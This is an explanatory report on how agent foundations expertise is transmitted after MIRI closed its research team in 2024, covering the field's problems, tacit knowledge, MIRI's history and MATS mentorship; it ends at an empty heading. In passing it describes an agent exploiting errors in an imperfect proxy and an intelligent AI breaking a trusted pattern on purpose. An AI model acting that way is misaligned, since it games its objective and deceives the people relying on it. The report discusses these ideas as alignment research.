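# How agent foundations expertise is passed on after MIRI closed its research team

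## What agent foundations researchers know beyond their published results

Agent foundations is a small branch of AI alignment theory, the study of how to make very capable AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers try to work out what agents, goals, reasoning and trust are in mathematical terms, because they doubt that anyone can build such systems safely without this understanding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, named the field and was its main employer until 2024, when it closed its agent foundations team.

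The field's theorems are in public papers and forum posts. Its researchers also know a good deal that they have not written down, such as which definitions look promising and then fail, or when a problem is no longer worth the time. When MIRI had a research team, a newcomer could hope to learn this by working alongside its members. Newcomers now learn it, if at all, from fellowships, a seminar, a taught course and a few conferences. It is hard to tell whether they do, partly because people use words like "taste" and "tacit knowledge" to mean several different things.

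### Two of the field's questions

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He watches a screen, presses buttons and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot carry a complete model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so she can alter herself, perhaps for the worse. The action she takes is also a fact about the world she is trying to reason about.

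Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, the agent who is separate from his environment, but nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy, who is part of hers. AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, none of the environments it considers could contain it.

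The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can go wrong when it reasons about itself. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. It has access to its own source code, and it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. With a long enough search, the program always takes the 5, even though the rule looks safe. The argument for this uses a statement P, "if the program takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

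  1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the 5.

  2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true, and the program did not take the 10.

  3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program's own proof system can establish this.

  4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

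  5. So a proof of P exists, the program finds it, and it takes the 5.

More thinking does not help, because the longer search produces the mistake. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not help either. An agent certain it will take the 5 gives taking the 10 a probability of zero, so the expected value of taking the 10 becomes zero divided by zero.

Another question is when one mind can trust another that is more capable. The obvious case is a person relying on an AI system, but an agent that expects to learn and improve has the same problem with its own future self. According to MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the agent should be able to trust that its successor will apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without being able to predict what the successor will do, much as a traveller plans the route to a new city without planning each step. This is called Vingean reflection, and attempts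 at it can fail in two ways. If the agent trusts its successor because the two reason alike, it has to accept, for every statement, that if its own reasoning proves the statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove every statement, including false ones, so its reasoning is inconsistent. If the agent instead trusts its later self for no reason, it can put off a task for ever, always confident that it will do the task later. The positive results that MIRI describes cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome.

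### A narrow and a broad sense

In the narrow sense, agent foundations is MIRI's original research agenda. Its core was what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which consisted of decision theory, Vingean reflection, and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out). The agenda also covered value learning (how a system could learn what people want) and corrigibility (how to build a system that lets people correct it). *Embedded Agency* mostly restates these problems and adds one, how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole. MIRI chose the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish this work from a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that it published in 2016.

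In its broad sense, which has become the ordinary one, agent foundations covers any attempt at a mathematical account of agency that might help with AI safety. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the aim to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how objects move. According to Altair, some researchers study what an ideal agent should do, others which systems count as agents, and others how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle. Altair, who began independent work in the field in 2022, studies what optimization is and does not work on decision theory, which was central at MIRI. The online forums where most of the work appears use the term just as broadly. The Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* page includes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of imprecise probability for minds that cannot model the whole world. By August 2026, LessWrong's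 *Agent foundations* page included posts on sequence prediction and on games played in mortal populations.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea that experts know more than they write down comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without knowing how, or while being wrong about how. Polanyi's explanation was that a person performing a skill relies on many details while attending to something else, and that focusing on the details ruins the performance, as when a batsman misses the ball because he is looking at the bat.

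On this account, intellectual skills work the same way, so it is relevant to a theoretical field. A medical student who has learned the symptoms of diseases from textbooks still cannot diagnose until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. A taxonomist needs years of work before they can classify a new insect. Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap which the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and that in closing it the pupil finds out something the teacher could not say. This was his reply to the objection that teachers must be able to tell what they know, since they teach these skills. *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, in Veritas Journal, adds that the apprentice picks up, by imitation, rules that the master does not explicitly know, and can do so only by trusting the master more or less uncritically.

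Harry Collins, a sociologist who came to tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a laser, thinks Polanyi made it seem more mysterious than it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins separates it into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been, either because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert does not realise that the learner needs it. Agent foundations probably has a lot of it. A definition that failed after two months of work rarely appears in a paper, and the people who watched it fail may assume that everyone knows it does not work.

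Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Agent foundations has little of it, because the work is done on a whiteboard. Trained recognition may be an exception, as when an experienced theorist sees at a glance that a proposal will run into Löb's theorem. This resembles a physician recognising a disease, and it probably counts as somatic if the brain is considered part of the body. Collins thinks somatic knowledge could in principle be made explicit.

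Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the work, but how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable is a social judgement, and Collins does not foresee anyone being able to write it out in full. The equivalent in agent foundations is the sense of what would count as an answer. Altair calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its basic objects, and describes the daily work as getting rid of confusion. How to tell when a confusion has been resolved is the sort of standard that people absorb from each other.

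Relational knowledge can be passed on with little effort, by writing it up or asking the right person, while collective knowledge takes time spent with people who have it. But Collins points out that all three kinds feel the same to the learner and usually occur together. So a fellow who reports that they could only have learned something by being there may be right, or may have learned something that a clear five-page write-up would have taught them.

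### Research taste

People in AI safety talk about research taste more than any other kind of unwritten knowledge. MATS Research, which runs a programme placing fellows with AI safety mentors, defines it in a 2026 report on the field's talent needs as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. The report calls taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". The report is based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and MATS Research presents it as a synthesis of impressions, without statistics. Most interviewees work in areas with more experiments and more jobs than agent foundations. But they hire people, and they expect taste to become more valuable as AI systems take over the execution of research.

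Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has given one of the more concrete accounts of how people acquire this kind of knowledge. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he splits research ability into taste, which is choosing good problems and good ways to attack them, and technique, which is carrying out the work. People pick up technique by working side by side, for instance when two programmers share a screen. Taste is probably harder to pass on, because testing an idea often takes months and a researcher learns only a few times a year whether they chose well. To get feedback sooner, Olah (2021) suggests in *Research Taste Exercises* that researchers list their research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones on which they and the mentor still disagree after some thought.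 A mentor's rating is a less reliable signal than doing the project, but a researcher can get far more ratings than they can finish projects.

The need for a shortcut is greater in agent foundations. Altair expects even incremental results to take years, and hopes for something like a first paper by the end of year three and a substantial body of results by year six. At that rate, a researcher could take a whole career to get the feedback that someone training neural networks gets in a year or two, so newcomers will have to rely mostly on other people's judgement to learn how good their own is.

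Christian Szegedy, in one of the replies Olah collected, says most of his research errors came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, while most of his best work was on ideas that everybody had dismissed. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since nobody hears from the people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere. He also thinks many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. Szegedy's view differs from Polanyi's, in which the apprentice trusts the master. The two positions may suit different stages, since a beginner with no taste has little to lose by borrowing a mentor's.

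In most sciences, experiments have corrected the mentors' own taste, but agent foundations runs hardly any. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends this on the grounds that the field studies agents more powerful than any that exist, and that it lacks understanding of facts it already has. Altair's precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in much the same way, without experiments. A critical commenter on the post answers that this is one lucky case, because people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. The commenter adds that a theory of agency ought to yield testable claims about humans and present AI models. Another commenter replies that most experiments are forgotten too, and that reasoning from first principles also produced information theory and much of relativity. The critic has the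 stronger argument on one point, which is that a shared sense of what is promising can be wrong for a long time if nothing outside the group corrects it, so a programme could pass on its mentors' taste faithfully without establishing whether that taste is good.

### A theorem and the reasons for its definitions

Quantilization, one of the constructions in MIRI's account of delegation, illustrates the limits of a published result. Suppose an agent scores actions using an imperfect proxy for what people want. If it takes the highest-scoring action, it may well pick one where the proxy is most wrong. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction f, by proxy score, of a trusted probability distribution over actions. If the proxy overrates actions by at most c on average under that distribution, the quantilizer's expected overrating is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the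 overrating is in the top fraction. If f is 1%, this bound is 100c.

A reader with a first course in probability can check the quantilizer bound, but needs more than that to see why MIRI was not satisfied with it. One complaint is that nobody has said where the trusted distribution comes from. Another is that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. Most people who had followed the proof would not think of the second complaint. It matters only to someone who already expects a good definition of an agent to survive self-modification, and who cares about this more than about a tidy bound.

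The reasons are published in this case, but often they are not, and even a written list of tests leaves a lot to judgement. Altair checks proposed definitions of optimization, loosely the steering of a system into a smaller set of states, against examples that include a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, and biological evolution. If a definition counts the ball as an optimizer, either the definition is wrong or the ball should count as one after all. Someone using the list still has to judge when an example should overrule the definition.

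Demski makes a similar point about recruits. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes the mentorship he offers, he says an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. He warns that someone with great mathematical depth and no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting.

### What would count as evidence

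Four questions help to establish whether a programme passed on anything of this kind.

  1. What could learners do afterwards that they could not have done from reading? Reproducing a known proof does not count. Abandoning a bad definition before the mentor objects to it would, and so would posing a problem that other researchers take up.

  2. Who judged it? The employers whom MATS Research interviewed give little weight to ordinary academic references, since every professor calls their students brilliant. They give a lot to evaluations from safety researchers whose standards they know. Even so, a mentor who praises a fellow's taste may mean that the fellow has come to agree with them.

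  3. How long did it take? Some of the same employers find three-month projects too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

  4. Would the same people have done as well without the programme?

The last of these concerns selection effects. A programme that picks the most promising few from a large pool will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Selection can be valuable in itself. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Such trials would be useful even if they taught participants nothing, and longer fellowships may owe part of their record to the same kind of screening. The best check would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed admission. Without that, evidence that particular people changed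 during a programme is more useful than a list of where its alumni now work.

Participants' satisfaction scores can't be used to answer any of the four questions. A fellow usually fills in the form in the final week, long before anyone can know whether they chose a good problem. Fellows also haven't tried spending the same months alone with the same papers, so they can't compare the two. Recognizing an improvement in your own taste requires taste, so those who learned least are badly placed to report it. A high score does show that people enjoyed themselves and might come back, which matters because the field is small and needs to keep its members.

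## MIRI's agent foundations team and its closure in 2024

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Over the next few years it built a pathway into the field that started with local discussion groups, continued with a summer programme and research workshops, and ended with a job at its office in Berkeley, California. Only a handful of people completed every stage, and several of the best-known participants went into other kinds of AI safety research.

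### How the researchers worked together

In March 2019 MIRI released the *Alignment Research Field Guide* (MIRI, 2019) for outside groups that wanted to do this kind of research. The guide's method resembles how MIRI says it made much of its own progress. Participants begin a session by listing questions on a whiteboard, preferably about things they do not know how to do. They choose the question that interests them most, write down what they think they know about it, and keep restating their claims until each is definitely true or definitely false. They are not supposed to read the whole literature first, because there is always more to read and because MIRI thought that people who start by reading often assume that others know what they need to learn.

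MIRI also found that conversations went better between two people at a time. One, the "transmitter", tries to explain an idea that may still be partly wrong. The other, the "receiver", rephrases it, looks for at least two things it could mean, and tries to write it down in logic. The receiver holds back criticism until there is a firm proposal, then looks for ways to break it. Anyone else present mostly listens.

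Most of this is what Collins calls relational knowledge, since MIRI could write it down once it had a reason to. The guide is much less help in choosing a question. Its advice is to follow one's own taste, partly because MIRI did not want a hundred people working from the same assumptions. A group could therefore follow every step and still spend a year on a question that a MIRI researcher would have quickly dropped.

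### Workshops, summer fellows and local groups

People who wanted to learn which ideas a MIRI researcher would have dropped had to work with one. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 workshops between November 2012 and July 2018. The first had four participants and lasted eight days. In April 2013, twelve people spent three weeks on several problems, and one result was a paper on how programs could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other's code. In 2015, MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. It reserved some other workshops for people who had attended before.

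Four members of MIRI's agent foundations team, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, attended workshops before they joined MIRI. Demski first came in July 2013, when he was at the University of Southern California. He returned in 2015 and 2016, and was on MIRI's staff by November 2017. Garrabrant and Eisenstat both attended a workshop on decision theory in May 2015. Two years later MIRI hired Eisenstat from Google, and also hired Marcello Herreshoff, one of the four people at the first workshop (MIRI, 2017). Benson-Tilsen collaborated on "Logical Induction", MIRI's paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, before he joined in June 2017 (Foresight Institute, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*). So MIRI hired people it had watched at work, in some cases for about four years, and who had also had time to absorb its standards.

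The lists also include Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Jacob Steinhardt, Owain Evans, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, who became prominent in other branches of AI safety. Leike later co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI. Much of their success is probably explained by MIRI having selected able people. Christiano attended the first workshop, so MIRI had chosen him before it had any programme to teach him in. He also developed his own research agenda, distinct enough that MIRI held a workshop in 2017 on where it overlapped with agent foundations. Able people could evidently spend weeks with MIRI's researchers and still take a different view of what to work on.

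The summer fellows programme was shorter and took more people. MIRI ran it every year from 2015 to 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), that year's programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course in MIRI's research agenda, three doing research together, and the last three on activities such as forecasting practice and one-to-one conversations with MIRI's researchers. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme, and presented this as evidence that the programme helped it identify people to hire. With only three days of joint research, the programme seems better suited to selecting researchers than to training them.

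In 2018 the programme had more than 170 applicants for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before (MIRI, 2018). MIRI also took six interns for ten weeks that summer. Many of them worked on one of the team's own problems, tiling agents, which is the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep some desirable property, such as being safe. The internship was probably the closest MIRI came to offering an apprenticeship to people it had not yet hired.

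MIRI also supported local groups called MIRIx. Garrabrant and a few others had started running workshops modeled on MIRI's, and MIRI suggested the name, by analogy with TEDx. It paid the groups' basic expenses and sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting. MIRI lists 15 groups, in places as far apart as Los Angeles, Tel Aviv and Kagoshima. Meetings ranged from a few friends reading a paper over snacks to research workshops lasting several days, and MIRI openly hoped to find future workshop guests and employees this way. At least one group produced its own research. MIRI (2016) reported that Evan Lloyd had represented the Los Angeles group at a conference on artificial general intelligence, with a talk on logical uncertainty. Lloyd had attended the same workshop as Garrabrant and Eisenstat the year before.

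### Research kept private by default

Outsiders saw less of MIRI's work from late 2018, when Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) that most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. The policy applied most strongly to a set of projects begun in 2017, in which researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. Agent foundations work continued alongside these projects, partly in public, and MIRI still pointed newcomers to a set of exercises by Garrabrant and to some recent small results.

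One reason for the policy was that a better understanding of AI could help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. Soares compared two advances in mathematics. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds to track rounding errors, but it doesn't make computation faster. If MIRI's findings turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI could safely publish them all. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its findings would resemble.

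Another reason, Soares said, was that he and others shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to check. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, the researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely.

Soares also thought most outsiders would gain little from seeing the work so early. He compared it to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism by intuition but could pass it on only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations that anyone with the mathematics could use. On this view, there is little point in teaching an immature intuition, because it will spread by itself once somebody turns it into a result.

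The Faraday example supports the opposite policy about as well. By Soares's account, Maxwell arrived at the equations by reading Faraday's work, which a policy like MIRI's would have restricted to Faraday's colleagues.

Soares kept meeting people who had read some of MIRI's papers, tried to infer why MIRI was doing the research, and got it badly wrong. He partly blamed his own academic papers, which poorly explained what he had been confused about before he had the result. He concluded that outsiders got little from his explanations, so MIRI would lose little by giving fewer. But the same experience could have led MIRI to publish more of its reasons and fewer polished theorems.

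MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and see which ones worked, making it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would also get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. MIRI hoped to make up for some of the lost recruitment, partly through four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, but expected to feel the full effect of most of the other drawbacks.

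Demski gave a less favourable account after he left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he describes feeling burned out by highly secretive work. He says there was always an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. He also thinks secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback loops of public research, though he notes that some people at MIRI disagree.

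Neither side has measurements, and both may be right about what they saw. Working in private can make it easier to come up with ideas but slower to find their flaws, because fewer people can criticize them. Demski's testimony should probably count for more on the long-run effect, because he had more than five years' experience of the policy, while Soares was writing at its start. The policy was also harder on learners than on staff, because colleagues at MIRI could still see each other's definitions fail, while students in other cities lost much of what little chance they had to see this.

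### From the strategy update to the closure

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had said it would not share the technical details any time soon, so outsiders could learn little from its failure. The agent foundations team continued at the same size through 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it, so the route that had led Demski and Eisenstat to Berkeley was of little use to newcomers well before the team closed.

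In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI could arrive without many further breakthroughs. Politicians and the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI predicted, so an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI seemed less hopeless.

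MIRI still planned to fund a range of research, but Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further than the official strategy. They believed that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting to solve alignment. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation.

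By April, as Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter, Thiergart and one colleague were setting up a technical AI governance team, which they planned to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year. In June MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team within MIRI, had become increasingly pessimistic that its kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds while MIRI handled its legal and financial administration, but decided against both.

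Lack of money does not explain the decision. At the end of 2024 MIRI had about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, when it was still paying for the team. MIRI also ended the MIRIx programme in 2024.

A reader of the June announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support the research that people would need to do during the pause. Someone who worked at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. The same person thought the field's existence was good on balance. Another commenter asked for a postmortem on MIRI's agent foundations work. An account of which ideas the team had abandoned, and why, might have been more useful to newcomers than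 another theorem.

### Where the researchers went

Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on applying for grants and looking for a job. More than a month after losing his post, he had no funding and set up a page where readers could pay him directly. Several people, inside and outside MIRI, advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He decided to continue working on tiling agents and to make his work more open, for instance by holding public research calls. He now also mentors a stream in the MATS programme.

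Benson-Tilsen left the field and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline engineering (heritable changes to human genes) as a way to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. His profile on Manifund, a site for funding projects, still described this as his work in 2026. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded after seven years at MIRI that he was not smart enough to solve alignment, and he does not think anybody is. In the interview *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (Doom Debates, 2025), he argues for stopping the development of very capable AI in the meantime. His pessimism has led him to priorities close to those of Soares and Yudkowsky.

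Garrabrant and Eisenstat left to work independently, on the terms MIRI had announced for the whole team. Soares and Yudkowsky, the two people who had sponsored the team, stayed at MIRI after its members left, Soares as president and Yudkowsky as a senior researcher. Technical alignment research remains a small part of MIRI's work.

One person who was trying to find the team a new home had first written an open letter against the closure, but did not publish it. In the letter, this person argued that the research might be critical, and that the field should be ready for a time when AI systems could speed it up. After talking to the researchers, the letter writer decided that they would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own problems than staying in an organisation with so little hope in their work. In mid-2024 the team had no agreed leader or common agenda, and an umbrella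 body for individual researchers seemed the most likely outcome. AFFINE, a network set up for former staff, now offers some of the support such a body would provide.

### Whether the team's judgement was worth preserving

Before the closure, alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave a reason to worry about losing groups like MIRI's. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, he argues that much scientific progress comes from what he calls pockets of deep expertise, small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time. Outsiders find them hard to judge because their progress is partial. A group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, so it can neither answer the whole question nor build anything that works.

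MIRI's team fits this description well. It had developed logical induction, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. But it still had no good general account of how an agent should reason about actions it will not take, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. A funder can see that the theory is unfinished, but the people who worked on it also know which ways of finishing it have already failed.

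The members kept that knowledge when the team closed, and can still explain to a student why a definition does not work. The collective part is more fragile, because a shared sense of what would count as an answer depends on people continuing to argue with each other. It may fade or split once they work in different places for different funders. But Gietelink Oldenziel also warns that the field has many "false prophets", and that not everyone who claims deep expertise is doing valuable work. He estimates that at least 90% of academic science is predictably irrelevant or bad in some other way. He advises acting like a venture capitalist and betting on a broad range of very specific projects, most of which will presumably fail. That is a good argument for having some groups like MIRI's, but it does not establish that MIRI's was one of the good ones, because outsiders can find it hard to tell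 a good group from one that has been wrong for ten years.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, organized an extensive review of five agent foundations results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. It found the work especially difficult to evaluate. It recommended a $500,000 grant because of other considerations, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research".

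The reason MIRI gave for closing the team was a lack of time, so its later pessimism need not mean that it had chosen the wrong problems. The people who had chosen them did give up on them, and in January 2024 MIRI said that it had itself made little progress compared with what was needed. But someone can believe that a question is the right one and still expect nobody to answer it in the next ten years. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years. A person who expects it in forty, or who thinks that governments will agree to a long pause, could accept nearly everything else MIRI believed and still want the team to continue.

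Some people with a machine learning background make a more damaging criticism, that MIRI repeated an old mistake in AI. For decades, clever researchers assumed that intelligence has a clear logical core that people can write down and inspect. The best-known example is Cyc, a long-running attempt to build an AI out of logical rules about the everyday world. Speech and vision researchers gave up on this idea sooner, because their data were plainly large arrays of numbers, and the systems that worked on them contained large matrices that nobody could read. On this view, MIRI's papers treated alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution, and its researchers trained each other to admire the wrong kind of elegance.

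This criticism is partly unfair to MIRI's beliefs about how AI would be built. Yudkowsky had attacked Cyc and similar projects for years, and at least one of the critics accepted the correction and deferred to people who had read the papers more closely. A theory of what agents are also doesn't require anyone to build an agent out of logic, just as thermodynamics applies to engines whose designers don't know it. The criticism is stronger against the projects that MIRI began in 2017, which looked for new foundations for optimization and for parts of thinking that could be made transparent. MIRI said at the time that it was not returning to old-fashioned, rule-based AI. But the projects still depended on designing a capable system that people could understand, and three years later MIRI had largely given up on that approach.

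Critics also say that agent foundations researchers have persistently failed to connect their idealized agents to real systems. Demski thinks, from his own experience, that secrecy deprived MIRI's research of some feedback, which makes the worry about uncorrected taste harder to dismiss in MIRI's case.

A researcher whom MIRI once supported partly agrees, saying that MIRI was an echo chamber, deferred too much to its founders' preferences and paid too little attention to earlier work in other fields. But the researcher thinks MIRI's main questions are still essential to any serious attempt at alignment, and that MIRI discouraged people from working on them without showing that they were bad. Because MIRI had invented the agenda, many people concluded when it declared defeat that any similar approach must fail too. Its extreme pessimism also gave people a reason to look elsewhere, because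 if MIRI was right they were doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong. The researcher adds that a poor understanding of AI is a reason to worry, but also a reason not to be sure of failure.

As a remedy, the same researcher proposes a community with its own organisations, conferences, training programmes and university labs. Its members would combine mathematical theory with experiments that test the theorists' hypotheses, so that they could correct their ideas using more than each other's opinions.

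## Mentorship streams in the MATS programme

Newcomers to agent foundations can apply through MATS to spend about three months working on the research of Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI. The programme has run since the winter of 2021–22 and covers most kinds of AI safety research, of which agent foundations is a small part. MATS surveys its fellows and mentors and publishes many of the results, which provide some evidence about what a short mentorship achieves.

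### How the programme works

MATS divides its work into tracks and streams. A track is a broad area, such as empirical research, policy or theory. A stream is smaller and consists of one or more mentors, their research agenda and the fellows who work on it. Applicants first choose tracks, then apply to particular streams.

MATS planned its largest cohort so far for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors a year earlier (MATS, 2025). The main phase is ten to twelve weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley, with some fellows in London. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year and paid fellows $5,000 a month. The winter 2027 cohort will last twelve weeks, and MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows in technical streams can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, though those proving theorems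 about trust may have little use for it.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning, obstacles and deadlines. MATS began offering this support partly because, as it observed in 2023, mentors often had only an hour or two a week for each fellow and spent it on technical matters. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through the programme, and they present their work at a symposium at the end.

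Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who do. A successful fellow can therefore spend more than a year on one question, although mentors usually give less time during the extension.

MATS is also opening a Residency in early 2027, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. It has three versions. Bridge is for experienced researchers moving into AI safety from neighbouring fields. Anchor is a two-year staff position for people who want to develop their own agenda without doing a doctorate or a postdoc. Incubation is for founders of new agendas or organisations. Two years would suit the slow pace of agent foundations much better than ten weeks. But the Residency is for people who already have a substantial body of work and can direct their own research, so it gives useful time to researchers whose taste has already formed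 but doesn't offer an apprenticeship.

### Demski's stream

Demski's stream is about when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. In his description for MATS, he bases this question on the view that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Researchers can't prove safety without assumptions, but they can keep track of the assumptions they make and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. Demski thinks people still don't know how to build such an argument when it involves trusting an intelligent agent. Past behaviour is a weaker guide than usual, because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, sometimes on purpose.

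He starts with the simplest case, an agent that has to trust itself, and hopes to work up to people trusting AI systems. If the research goes well, it should produce advice for the engineers who build those systems. In a more speculative line of work, he tries to guess this advice early so that people can test it on present systems.

Fellows must know some probability and expected utility theory and be able to read and write proofs. Demski would also like them to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it made its observations. He cares less whether they know logical induction. A fellow can learn both from published work, so he is asking people to learn the published results beforehand and use their time with him for other things.

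Demski's rule that fit is roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill favours applicants with a balance of the two. Someone with 5 out of 10 in each would score 25, while someone with 9 in one and 1 in the other would score 9. But he says that someone with excellent philosophy and almost no mathematics could still be an acceptable fit, though they would probably struggle to produce or check proofs. The philosophical skill he wants is close to research taste, so he selects for some of what a fellow might hope to learn from him.

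In the first two weeks, Demski talks through the current state of his research, asks each fellow what interests them, and aims to settle on a topic. After that, each fellow by default has an hour alone with him each week and a two-hour group meeting, which outside collaborators may join.

Demski had mentored a similar group in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, which organises project teams. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Demski reports that two of his four mentees, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of his paper "Understanding Trust". He had drafted it in 2024, before the project began, so their co-authorship is only weak evidence that they learned to choose problems. It is more encouraging that the group's meetings were still going in January 2026. As the project was ending, most members had planned to keep meeting every Thursday, and in *Understanding Trust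 overview presentations* Demski invited others to join.

Demski's next paper, "Communication & Trust", changed one of the assumptions. "Understanding Trust" had treated self-modification as a separate class of actions, whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the later paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is closer to Emmy's situation, since she is made of the same parts as the world she acts on. A reader can see that the assumption changed, but someone in the weekly meetings could ask Demski what was wrong with the old one and which replacements he had rejected.

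He recorded most of the 2025 meetings, hoping to publish them as an explanation of his agenda. But he disliked listening to himself, which made it hard to edit the videos or review other people's edits. By January 2026 he had put two online almost unedited, with more to follow. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, as the difficulty of editing kept it private for most of a year.

### What thirty hours can carry

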